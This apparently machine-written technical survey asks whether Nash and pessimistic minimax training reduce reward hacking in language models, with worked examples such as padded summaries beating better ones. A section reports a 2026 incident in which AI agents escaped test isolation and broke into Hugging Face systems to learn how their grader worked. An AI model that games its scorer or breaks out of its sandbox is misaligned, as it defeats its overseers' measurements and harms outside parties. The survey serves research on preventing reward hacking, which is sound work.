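# Whether minimax or Nash-style training reduces reward hacking in language models

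## Reward hacking, preference models and training as a game

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained to maximise a score raises the score without doing better at the task the score is meant to measure. It was a problem before language models. For example, a well-known game-playing program that was meant to race a boat learned to keep hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. It matters for language models because developers train them using imperfect scores, which may come from a second model fitted to people's ratings or from a set of automatic tests. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a similar method. They sample responses from the model, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

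In recent years several research groups have reformulated this scoring stage as a game, in which the model trains against an opponent instead of maximizing one fixed score. Whether this reduces reward hacking depends heavily on what the opponent is. Papers use the word "minimax" for games with different kinds of opponents, which obscures this distinction.

### What counts as reward hacking

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The proxy reward is the signal used in training, and the true reward is the quality that signal is meant to measure.

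When people compare pairs of summaries, they often pick the longer one, since it usually covers more of the article. A reward model, a learned function that gives each response a single score, picks up this pattern from their choices. Training a policy to maximise that score then pushes it towards longer summaries, whether or not the extra words add anything. Past some point the summaries get worse while the score keeps rising. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces reward hacking to spurious correlations of this kind, where the reward favours a behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself.

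The models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) wrote longer summaries than the reference ones because human labellers preferred longer ones. This preference was partly a flaw in the training signal, but the extra length also made the summaries somewhat better. At every length, the models also beat a baseline trained only to imitate existing summaries, so padding cannot account for the whole gain.

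A starker example comes from question answering and dialogue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a collection of human-rated answers to open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When they compared answers of similar length, grouped into bins 20 tokens wide, only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT remained, compared with 27% on a synthetic dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they may also favor longer answers.

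Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the true reward has to fall. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) require optimisation to shift probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while degrading the true objective. A broader definition, which is easier to use in experiments, also includes harmless padding that earns reward without improving the output.

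Two other failures can look like reward hacking. If a summary has a wrong date because the policy misread the article, that is an ordinary error; the mistake earned no extra reward, and training did not push the policy towards it. If a policy trained on news stories writes poor summaries of legal contracts, it has generalised badly, and a sound scorer would give those summaries low scores. In reward hacking, the proxy score rises when quality does not. Bad generalisation and reward hacking are harder to separate when the *reward model* generalises badly, which is how the hacking of learned rewards usually starts. Strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where, as Wang and colleagues describe, superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score.

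Any realistic proxy reward can be hacked. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues as showing that a proxy is unhackable if and only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. This is slightly too strong, since a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does is also safe. But nobody has such a proxy for "a good summary", so the practical question is how far a model can be optimised against a given proxy before the proxy becomes unreliable.

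### From comparisons to scores, and the KL penalty

People are better at comparing two responses than at grading one, so most preference data consists of pairs with a winner. The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

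Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To fit a reward model, developers choose the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Ordinary training then maximises this one fixed reward, less a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

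$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term measures how much more likely the new policy's responses are under that policy than under the reference policy, on a log scale and averaged over those responses. It is zero when the new policy is the same as the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from the reference policy is penalized.

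This penalty is the standard defence against reward hacking, so a game-based method is only worth using if it works better. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that the penalty measures how far the policy has moved but ignores whether the reward model is reliable there. A policy is penalised as much for moving into a region the reward model understands well as for moving the same distance into one where its scores are guesswork. Experiments by Singhal and colleagues support this on a small scale. When they tripled the penalty coefficient, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but the policy won only 45% of comparisons against the one trained with the normal penalty. Length still explained about 85% of the remaining reward gain, so the stronger penalty reduced the amount of optimisation without much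 changing its kind.

### Preferences that no score can represent

A general preference model takes a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and directly returns the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that $y$ is preferred, without assuming that each response has an underlying score. The only constraint is consistency when the responses are swapped, so $P(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x)$. Bradley-Terry models are a special case, and many preference models cannot be represented by Bradley-Terry scores.

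The simplest preferences that a scalar reward cannot represent are cycles, as in this example adapted from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024). Three equal groups of raters compare summaries A, B and C. The first group always chooses A over B, the second B over C, and the third C over A. Each group flips a coin on the other two pairs. When the votes are pooled, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. To match these results, a scalar reward would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. The cycle comes from pooling the votes, since no single rater has a circular preference.

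When the groups are equal in size, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score. Suppose the A-over-B group shrinks from 33.3% of raters to 31.3% and the others grow equally. B now scores slightly higher than the other two, and a policy that only maximises reward, with no KL penalty, writes B every time. If the A-over-B group grows slightly instead, the same policy writes A every time. Munos and colleagues regard this abrupt switch as a poor reflection of a divided population, which seems fair. Their objection concerns which preferences a reward model can represent. Reward hacking is a separate problem, because a preference model can represent cycles perfectly and still overrate padded summaries.

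### A game on three responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let two players each submit a summary, let the preference model compare them, and pay each player its probability of winning minus one half. With the three equal groups of raters, the row player's probability of winning is:

| Row player submits | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
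| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Players may also randomise, so each is really choosing a policy. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a response drawn from $\pi$ beats one drawn from $\pi'$. A cautious row player looks for the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The resulting number is the minimax value of the game. A player who always submits A is guaranteed to win only 1/3 of the time, because the opponent can answer with C. A player who mixes all three equally wins exactly half the time whatever the opponent does, and no policy guarantees more, so the value is a winning probability of 1/2 (a payoff of zero). When both players use the equal mixture, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference game always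 has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, which follows from the swapping rule and von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. With the slightly unequal groups described above, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to 34.3% each on A and B and 31.3% on C.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the most that the best possible opponent could gain against it:

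$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Always submitting A has a gap of 1/6, since C wins 2/3 of the time. Tossing a coin between A and B halves that to 1/12; the best reply is now A, which wins 7/12. The equal mixture has a gap of zero. (Some papers report the gap for a pair of policies by adding both players' possible gains, which doubles these figures when the two policies are the same.)

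Game formulations of language model training usually keep the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues penalise each player for its own divergence from the reference policy, so the row player maximises $P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and they prove that this game has a unique equilibrium.

The equilibrium changes if we add a fourth summary, D, which is A with three sentences of padding. If the preference model has learned its raters' bias toward longer summaries, it might give D a 60% chance of beating each of the others. Always submitting D is then the equilibrium, with a duality gap of zero, despite the cycle among the other three and even if any careful reader would prefer A. A policy can therefore be exactly at the Nash equilibrium while hacking the preference model as much as possible.

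### Who the opponent is

In Nash training, the opponent is another policy, and a fixed preference model determines which response wins. No rival response beats the finished policy on average, but only according to that model. Munos and colleagues say that optimising preferences directly has the "potential to avoid reward hacking". They argue that a Bradley-Terry score depends on which other responses were in the training data, whereas an ideal preference model depends only on the two responses being compared, so it should lose accuracy more slowly as the policy changes. They concede that the advantage is less clear with limited data. Gupta and colleagues describe both preference models and reward models as unreliable outside the data they were fitted to, and call the resulting exploitation "preference hacking". The rival policy doesn't help against summary D, because it is trained with the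 same preference model and learns to pad as well.

Pessimistic training gives the opponent control of the referee. The developer specifies an ambiguity set, meaning the reward or preference models that count as possible, and the policy must do well under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

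Gupta and colleagues let the opponent choose any preference model that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead allows proxies that remain sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This protects against overconfidence. If the data contain enough short responses that raters preferred, a length-neutral model may fit almost as well as one that favors length. The opponent can then select the length-neutral model, and padding no longer earns extra reward. If raters preferred length so consistently that every model in the set favors it, pessimism makes no difference. The method of Gupta and colleagues combines both kinds of opponent, a rival policy and what they call a "preference player".

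Adversarial reward training trains an attacker policy to produce bad responses that score well. People or a stronger model label these responses, and the developer retrains the reward model or a separate detector on them. An attacker trained against the summariser's reward model would probably soon produce heavily padded summaries, and the retrained model would score them lower. Of the three approaches, only this one adds new information about where the reward signal is wrong, but it protects only against exploits that the attacker found or ones similar enough for the repair to carry over. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

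All of these are mathematically minimax problems, and papers describe them that way, but we can infer little about the others from a result for one. For example, a proof that Nash training converges is no evidence that a policy will be robust to errors in its reward.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary driver and reports that agents tried to cheat on their tasks by looking up solutions online, which did not improve their scores. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside evaluators, finds that the attack seemed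 to be mainly about learning how the automatic scorer worked, and less about stealing answers. In both accounts, the agents targeted the grader and the computer systems around it. The evidence for most game-based methods comes from much milder reward hacking, such as padding a summary, in small and mid-sized models trained on learned preferences. Training against a rival that writes better summaries, or with a more pessimistic estimate of what raters like, has no obvious bearing on an agent that can tamper with its own test. Extending those results to frontier agents therefore requires a separate argument and, in most cases, a separate experiment.

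## Nash training against a fixed preference model

The published algorithms for Nash training differ mainly in which opponent the policy trains against. This choice affects whether training reaches the equilibrium, but the equilibrium itself depends only on the preference model and, if there is a KL penalty, on the reference policy.

### Nash-MD

The main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, which improves a probability distribution by multiplying each probability by some factor and rescaling. Starting from the current policy $\pi_t$, it first builds an opponent by blending $\pi_t$ with the reference policy:

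$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The algorithm then works out how often each response would beat this opponent, and boosts the frequent winners:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})\right).$$

The blending serves as the KL penalty by pulling the policy slightly back towards the reference at every step. Munos and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the penalised game and the current policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas older methods such as fictitious play, where each player repeatedly responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies, only guarantee that the average of all the policies converges. Keeping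 many copies of a language model to form that average takes a lot of storage.

A language model has far too many possible responses to update one at a time, so the practical version, Nash-MD-PG, works from samples. For each prompt it draws a response $y$ from the current policy and a response $y'$ from the blended opponent. It then raises or lowers the probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

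A response that usually wins becomes more likely, unless the policy already favours it much more than the reference policy does.

The convergence proof doesn't apply to Nash-MD-PG, which takes one gradient step where the original solves an optimisation problem. Nash-MD-PG also blends the two policies token by token, which gives a slightly different opponent from blending whole responses. Even if the proof did apply, it would guarantee little at realistic settings. With the $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps that Munos and colleagues used, the bound on the divergence is about 12.5, which is very large.

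### Nash-EMA and self-play

Nash-EMA instead uses as the opponent a policy whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the parameters so far. This approximates fictitious play with little extra compute. Averaging neural networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their outputs, and Munos and colleagues give no guarantee that one approximates the other here, but they note that it has been a reasonable approximation elsewhere in deep learning.

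Self-play needs no separate opponent because a preference game is symmetric, so a single learner can play both sides. Swamy, Dann and colleagues used this symmetry in SPO, the method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SPO as a single learner rewarded by win rates on its own samples. SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), also updates the policy from estimated win rates. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them with each other, and the update raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how far its win rate is above or below one half.

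The theory behind such methods relies on low regret, which means that a learner does nearly as well over many rounds as the best fixed policy would have done in hindsight. The average of the learner's policies is then close to the equilibrium, but the latest policy may not be. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best reply to a policy that mostly writes A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. A developer who keeps only the final checkpoint therefore gets a policy that depends on when training stopped.

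A strong enough KL penalty stops this circling. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove that simple self-play converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game when the penalty exceeds a threshold that depends on how the policy is parameterised. Below the threshold, self-play may be unstable. They add a second penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, and prove that this method converges without the threshold. They also show that simple self-play has the same gradients, up to scaling and clipping, as Online IPO, so a method that looks like ordinary fitting to preference pairs, with no explicit opponent, can still be a Nash method.

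Sampling can also keep training away from the equilibrium. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which a related self-play method, INPO, stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium unless the number of samples grows exponentially with $1/\tau$. The policy only gets feedback on responses it writes, so training cannot promote a rare response that the policy never writes, whether that response is excellent or an exploit. A policy trained with a Nash method could therefore look robust only because training stopped well short of an equilibrium where the policy would exploit the preference model often.

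### The case that Nash training resists hacking

Scores cannot represent some preferences, such as cycles. A reward model has to distort these preferences, and ordinary training may then exploit the distortion. Nash training uses a preference model instead, but the practical gain can be small. Munos and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same comparisons of summaries. At its peak, the preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for the reward model. Both still disagreed with the raters on more than a fifth of the pairs.

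Munos and colleagues also claim that preference models depend less than reward models on the training data. They prove that if no scores can fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores change with the mix of responses in the data, whereas the output of an ideal preference model stays the same. They conclude that developers who alternate between training and collecting new data have to relearn a reward model each time but can keep a preference model and extend it.

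The result for preference models holds only for responses that appear in the data. Hacking usually starts with rare or unseen responses, where a preference model has to extrapolate just as a reward model does, so this is the weakest part of the argument. A preference model's predictions for familiar responses don't change when those responses become more common in the data, but that is no reason to trust its predictions for unfamiliar ones.

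If a response wins only by exploiting a weakness in typical answers, some other response should beat it, and Nash training should find that other response. This works only if the preference model ranks the better response higher. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) raises the same concern about learned evaluators in general. Munos and colleagues mention that people could compare responses during training instead, with no learned preference model. The policy would then have no model errors to exploit, but it could still learn to write responses that mislead the raters.

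### Three responses, three preference models

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a good one (A), a plain one (B) and a hack (H). A is truly the best. Each row of the table describes a different preference model, and each probability is the chance, according to that model, that the first response beats the second.

| Preference model | A over B | A over H | B over H | Nash equilibrium | Highest Bradley-Terry score |
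|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H beats both | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | H always | H |
| Cycle | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | A 20%, B 20%, H 60% | A |
| A beats both | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | A always | H |

The last column assumes that the three responses appear equally often in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate over the data, so the response with the highest average gets the top score. The equilibria are for games without a KL penalty.

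When H beats both, the equilibrium is to always write H, for the same reason as with the padded summary D. H also has the highest Bradley-Terry score, so maximizing that score gives the same result as Nash training.

In the cycle, the equilibrium is worse than the ordinary method. A wins 57% of its comparisons on average, counting a tie with itself, while H wins 50% and B 43%. A policy that maximises the Bradley-Terry score would therefore always write A, the right answer. But A's average is high because it beats B heavily, and it loses narrowly to H. A policy that a rival can beat isn't an equilibrium, so the equilibrium policy can't always write A. Against the 20/20/60 mixture, each response wins exactly half the time, and the policy writes the hack 60% of the time.

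When A beats both other responses, the result reverses. H has the highest average (63%, against 55% for A) because it beats the plain response 95% of the time. H might be a padded summary that looks far better than a bare one but slightly worse than a good one. This lopsided win raises H's Bradley-Terry score but doesn't help H at the equilibrium, because a policy that always writes H loses to A.

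Training to the Nash equilibrium can reduce reward hacking or make it worse, depending on the preference model's errors. The equilibrium ignores big wins over weak responses, which helps if a hack gets its high score that way. It hurts if the preference model wrongly gives the hack a narrow win over the best response. Which error is more common in real preference models is an empirical question that can't be settled mathematically.

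In the same examples, the response that the Bradley-Terry score favours depends on how common B is in the data. When A beats both H and B, the score favours H only if B makes up more than an eighth of the responses. In the cycle, it favours A only if B makes up more than a fifth. B becomes rarer as training improves the policy, so a reward model refitted to fresh samples would eventually switch from H to A in the first case and from A to H in the second. The Nash equilibrium would stay the same in both cases.

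A KL penalty changes these figures a great deal. If the reference policy in the cycle example produces H 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, the equilibrium at $\tau = 0.1$ is about 91% A, 5% B and 4% H. With the same preference model and game, the equilibrium at $\tau = 0.01$ is about 31% A, 11% B and 58% H. The stronger penalty keeps the hack rare mainly because the reference policy rarely produces it.

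### When preferences follow a score

Nash training differs most clearly from ordinary training when preferences contain cycles. If the preference model is exactly Bradley-Terry, there are no cycles, and the response with the highest score beats every other response at least half the time. Always writing that response is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one if no other response ties for the top score. With no KL penalty, Nash training and ordinary training therefore have the same solution, and if the top-scoring response is a hack, both methods produce it.

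Any difference in robustness must therefore have another cause. The preferences may not fit a score, the penalty may act differently in the two methods, or training may stop before it reaches the solution.

Munos and colleagues give a small example in which maximizing average score and maximizing win probability lead to different policies, even under Bradley-Terry preferences, because the policy is constrained. Three responses have scores of $0$, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and the policy must write the first exactly twice as often as the second. Writing the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third gives the best average score, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always writing the third. Yet always writing the third beats that mixture with probability 50/99. The mixture has the higher average because the second response scores very high, but an extreme score raises win probability much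 less than it raises the average. A KL penalty is a softer constraint that can have the same effect.

### A bounded payoff

At the equilibrium of the penalised game, the policy is the best reply to itself. The best reply under a KL penalty always has the same form, which is the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of the payoff. For the Nash policy $\pi^*$ this gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\tau}\right),$$

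while ordinary training gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Because a win probability lies between 0 and 1, Nash training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. A reward has no such limit unless someone imposes one, so a response with an abnormally high score gets an abnormally large boost.

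Suppose the reference policy writes a hack once in a million responses, every other response has a score of 0, and a faulty reward model gives the hack a score of 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary training multiplies the hack's odds by $e^{40}$, and the policy writes almost nothing else. If the same scores are converted into Bradley-Terry preferences, the hack beats any other response 98% of the time, only 48 percentage points better than a tie. With $\tau = 0.1$, Nash training multiplies its odds by about $e^{4.8}$, or 124, and the hack appears about once in 8,000 responses.

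Most of this apparent protection comes from setting $\tau$ and $\beta$ to the same number, although the two coefficients are on different scales. After trying several values of each, Munos and colleagues chose 0.05 for ordinary training and 0.008 for Nash training. At 0.008 the ceiling is $e^{125}$, which is too high to matter in practice. In the example above, lowering $\tau$ to 0.01 multiplies the hack's odds by about $e^{48}$, and the hack takes over again.

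A developer can also bound the payoff without a game, either by squashing an ordinary reward into the range from 0 to 1 or by training the policy to beat a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues used a fixed opponent, the starting model, in one of their runs. The resulting policy lost to every other policy they had trained, and they suspected it of "preference hacking". A bounded payoff is therefore a separate possible cause of any robustness that Nash training shows, and only an experiment that gives both methods the same payoff range can separate its effect from the game's.

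### How errors in the preference model carry over

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) shows how far the exact equilibrium of a learned preference model can be from the equilibrium of people's true preferences. It covers methods that choose among a language model's samples without changing its parameters. The paper's Best-of-Nash algorithm draws $N$ responses from the reference policy, uses the preference model to compare every pair, solves the resulting game and returns a response drawn from the equilibrium mixture. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the same equilibrium with repeated small updates, which is faster when $N$ is large.

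The bound depends on two quantities. One is the preference error $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between the learned and true win probabilities over pairs drawn from the reference policy. The other is coverage, defined as

$$C = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Despite the name, a large value of $C$ is bad. The maximum comes from a policy that always writes the reference policy's rarest response, so $C$ equals one divided by that response's probability. With enough samples, specifically $N \ge 4C\log(2/\varepsilon)$, Best-of-Nash has a true duality gap of at most $3\varepsilon C$. For Nash Mirror Descent the bound is $5\varepsilon C$. (They use the doubled version of the gap, which can never exceed 1.)

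The preference model that ranks H above both other responses shows why the bound has to include coverage. Suppose the reference policy produces H 1% of the time and splits the rest between A and B. People prefer A to H 90% of the time and B to H 80% of the time, but the model predicts 40% and 30%. It is wrong by 50 points on every comparison with H, but these comparisons are rare, so $\varepsilon$ is only 0.07. Someone checking the model on typical pairs would think it quite accurate. But its equilibrium is always H, and the true duality gap is 0.8. Coverage is 100 here, so the bound is 21, which holds but is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

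Drawing more samples makes this case worse. Best-of-Nash returns H whenever H is among the samples, which happens 1% of the time with one sample and 47% of the time with 64. Best-of-N, which picks the sample with the highest reward, has the same weakness. Hosseini and colleagues cite the finding that a larger $N$ keeps raising the estimated reward while true performance can fall. Replacing the highest score with an equilibrium doesn't fix this when the preference model is wrong about a rare response.

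They also prove a lower bound, using a learned model that gives one response a slight edge over all the others. The true preferences could make that response the best, or could make a second response narrowly better. An algorithm with access only to the learned model can't distinguish these cases, so the best it can do is hedge between them. Its gap in the worse of the two cases is at least $\varepsilon C/(2\sqrt{2})$. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8.5, so a better algorithm for solving the game can't improve much on the worst case. Doing better requires a more accurate preference model, a reference policy with better coverage, or more knowledge of where the errors are.

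Hosseini and colleagues report from earlier work that the best achievable loss for scalar-reward methods grows with the square root of a coverage term. In their own result for general preferences, the loss grows in direct proportion to coverage. They conclude that poor coverage does more damage when preferences are general. The two results measure error and loss differently, so this doesn't show that a Nash method will do worse on a given task. But it also doesn't support the idea that replacing scores with preferences makes a policy less sensitive to errors on rare responses.

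The bounds are of little use for realistic language models, because coverage is at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous for free text. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 64 samples, the theorem's condition on $N$ fails with more than five possible responses.

### What the inference-time experiments measured

Hosseini and colleagues tested their algorithms on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, covering summaries, general helpfulness and instruction following. In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote 64 responses per prompt, and a preference model of the same size compared them. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged the chosen response against a reference answer from the dataset. The table gives win rates, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows results for Borda selection, which picks the response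 with the highest average win rate under the same preference model.

| Dataset | Random sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Most of the gain comes from having a preference model choose among 64 responses, since Borda selection gets nearly all of it without solving a game. Best-of-Nash is ahead by about one point on two datasets and three on the other, but with 100 prompts each, these differences could easily be noise. To explain the close results, Hosseini and colleagues checked sets of 64 responses and found that in 73.8% of them, the response with the highest average also beat every other response individually. In that case, the equilibrium is to pick that response every time. They argue that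 the equilibrium still matters in the remaining cases, where picking the highest average carries no guarantee. This is reasonable in theory, but the win rates show little evidence of a benefit. The 73.8% figure also suggests that disagreements like those in the cycle and the "A beats both" example are a minority in this kind of data.

Another of their experiments compared Best-of-Nash, using a preference model, with Best-of-N, using a Bradley-Terry reward model. They trained both from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. Best-of-Nash won 68% of the time and Best-of-N 64%. The two methods differ in both the kind of model and the selection rule, so the four-point difference could come from either. They also fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model with Nash-MD-PG, which raised its win rate on HelpSteer2 from 34.2% to 41.5%. Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% on the same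 model without fine-tuning.

None of these experiments measured reward hacking. Hosseini and colleagues reported no hack rate, had no gold reward, and did not check whether the chosen responses exploited known biases of the preference model. Their closest test varied the number of samples on the summaries, and the win rate according to the judge rose steadily from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64. Because the judge was a different model from the one choosing the responses, this is weak evidence against severe over-optimisation up to 64 samples. However, the test would not reveal any bias that the two models share, and 64 samples apply far less optimisation pressure than a full training run.

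## Minimax training against uncertain preferences

When pessimistic training uses preferences instead of rewards, the opponent chooses both a rival policy $\pi'$ and a preference model from the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Minimax training against uncertain preferences targets reward hacking more directly than Nash training does, because it allows for errors in the preference model. If the set of possible preferences includes people's true preferences, then, ignoring the KL terms, the policy's true win rate against any rival is at least its worst-case value.

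In the reward version, only differences between scores matter, so an opponent could lower every score by the same amount without fitting the data any worse. Practical methods prevent this by measuring scores relative to a baseline policy or by fixing the average score.

How much protection this gives depends on which models are in the set, and also on which rivals the opponent may use.

### Why the rival has to be restricted

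Gupta and colleagues show with a small example that pessimism about preferences can backfire by making a policy write untested responses. Suppose response A certainly beats response B, but the data contain no comparisons with a third response, U. The ambiguity set then allows any result between U and the other two. If the policy always writes A, the opponent can play U and pick a preference model in which U always wins, and the same holds with A and U swapped. With no KL penalty, the policy maximizes its worst-case win rate by writing A half the time and U half the time, which guarantees a win rate of 25%.

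When training is pessimistic about rewards, an unseen response gets a low score, so the policy doesn't usually have to hedge against it. When training is pessimistic about preferences, the policy does have to hedge, because the opponent can also play the unseen response.

Their remedy, the restricted Nash objective, only lets the opponent use policies that the preference data cover well. In the example the opponent can now play only A or B, so always writing A wins at least half the time. Formally, the covered set consists of policies on which the models in $\mathcal{P}$ disagree by at most $C$ times as much as they do on the data, measured by average squared difference. A policy qualifies if it writes no response more than $\sqrt{C}$ times as often as the policy that produced the data. With no KL penalty, the restricted solution's true win rate against any covered policy is at least

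$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest average disagreement between two models in the set on pairs from the data.

The bound is loose. If $C = 4$ and the models disagree by one percentage point on average, it guarantees a win rate of only 10%. Guaranteeing 45% would require average disagreement below 0.016 percentage points.

The restriction is still valuable because it treats covered and uncovered responses differently. In the earlier example, the preference model wrongly ranks a hack, H, above a good response, A. If the data do not cover H, the opponent can't play it, so always writing A is safe. Always writing H is unsafe if H loses to A under even one plausible model in the set, which makes H unattractive.

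### P3O and PRPO

Nobody can solve this game exactly for a language model. P3O (Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization), the practical algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, approximates it with two learners, the policy and the preference player. The policy starts as the reference policy, and the preference player starts as the preference model $\hat P$ that best fits the data. Each iteration has four steps:

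1. Build a rival by blending a moving average of past policies with the data policy. A weight $\alpha$ sets the data policy's share.
2. Update the policy to win more often against this rival under the current preference model, with the usual KL penalty.
3. Update the preference model to make the policy win less often, with a penalty for departing from $\hat P$ on pairs from the data.
4. Update the moving average.

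Both learners use the same objective, which the policy maximises and the preference player minimises:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{mix}}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)\right].$$

The paper puts a minus sign in front of $\lambda$. Because the preference player minimises the whole expression, a minus sign would reward it for moving away from the data and push its predictions towards 0% and 100%. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the text describes the term as keeping the preference model close to the fit. PRPO's formula has the same error. An intermediate formula is also missing a factor of the KL coefficient in front of a logarithm.

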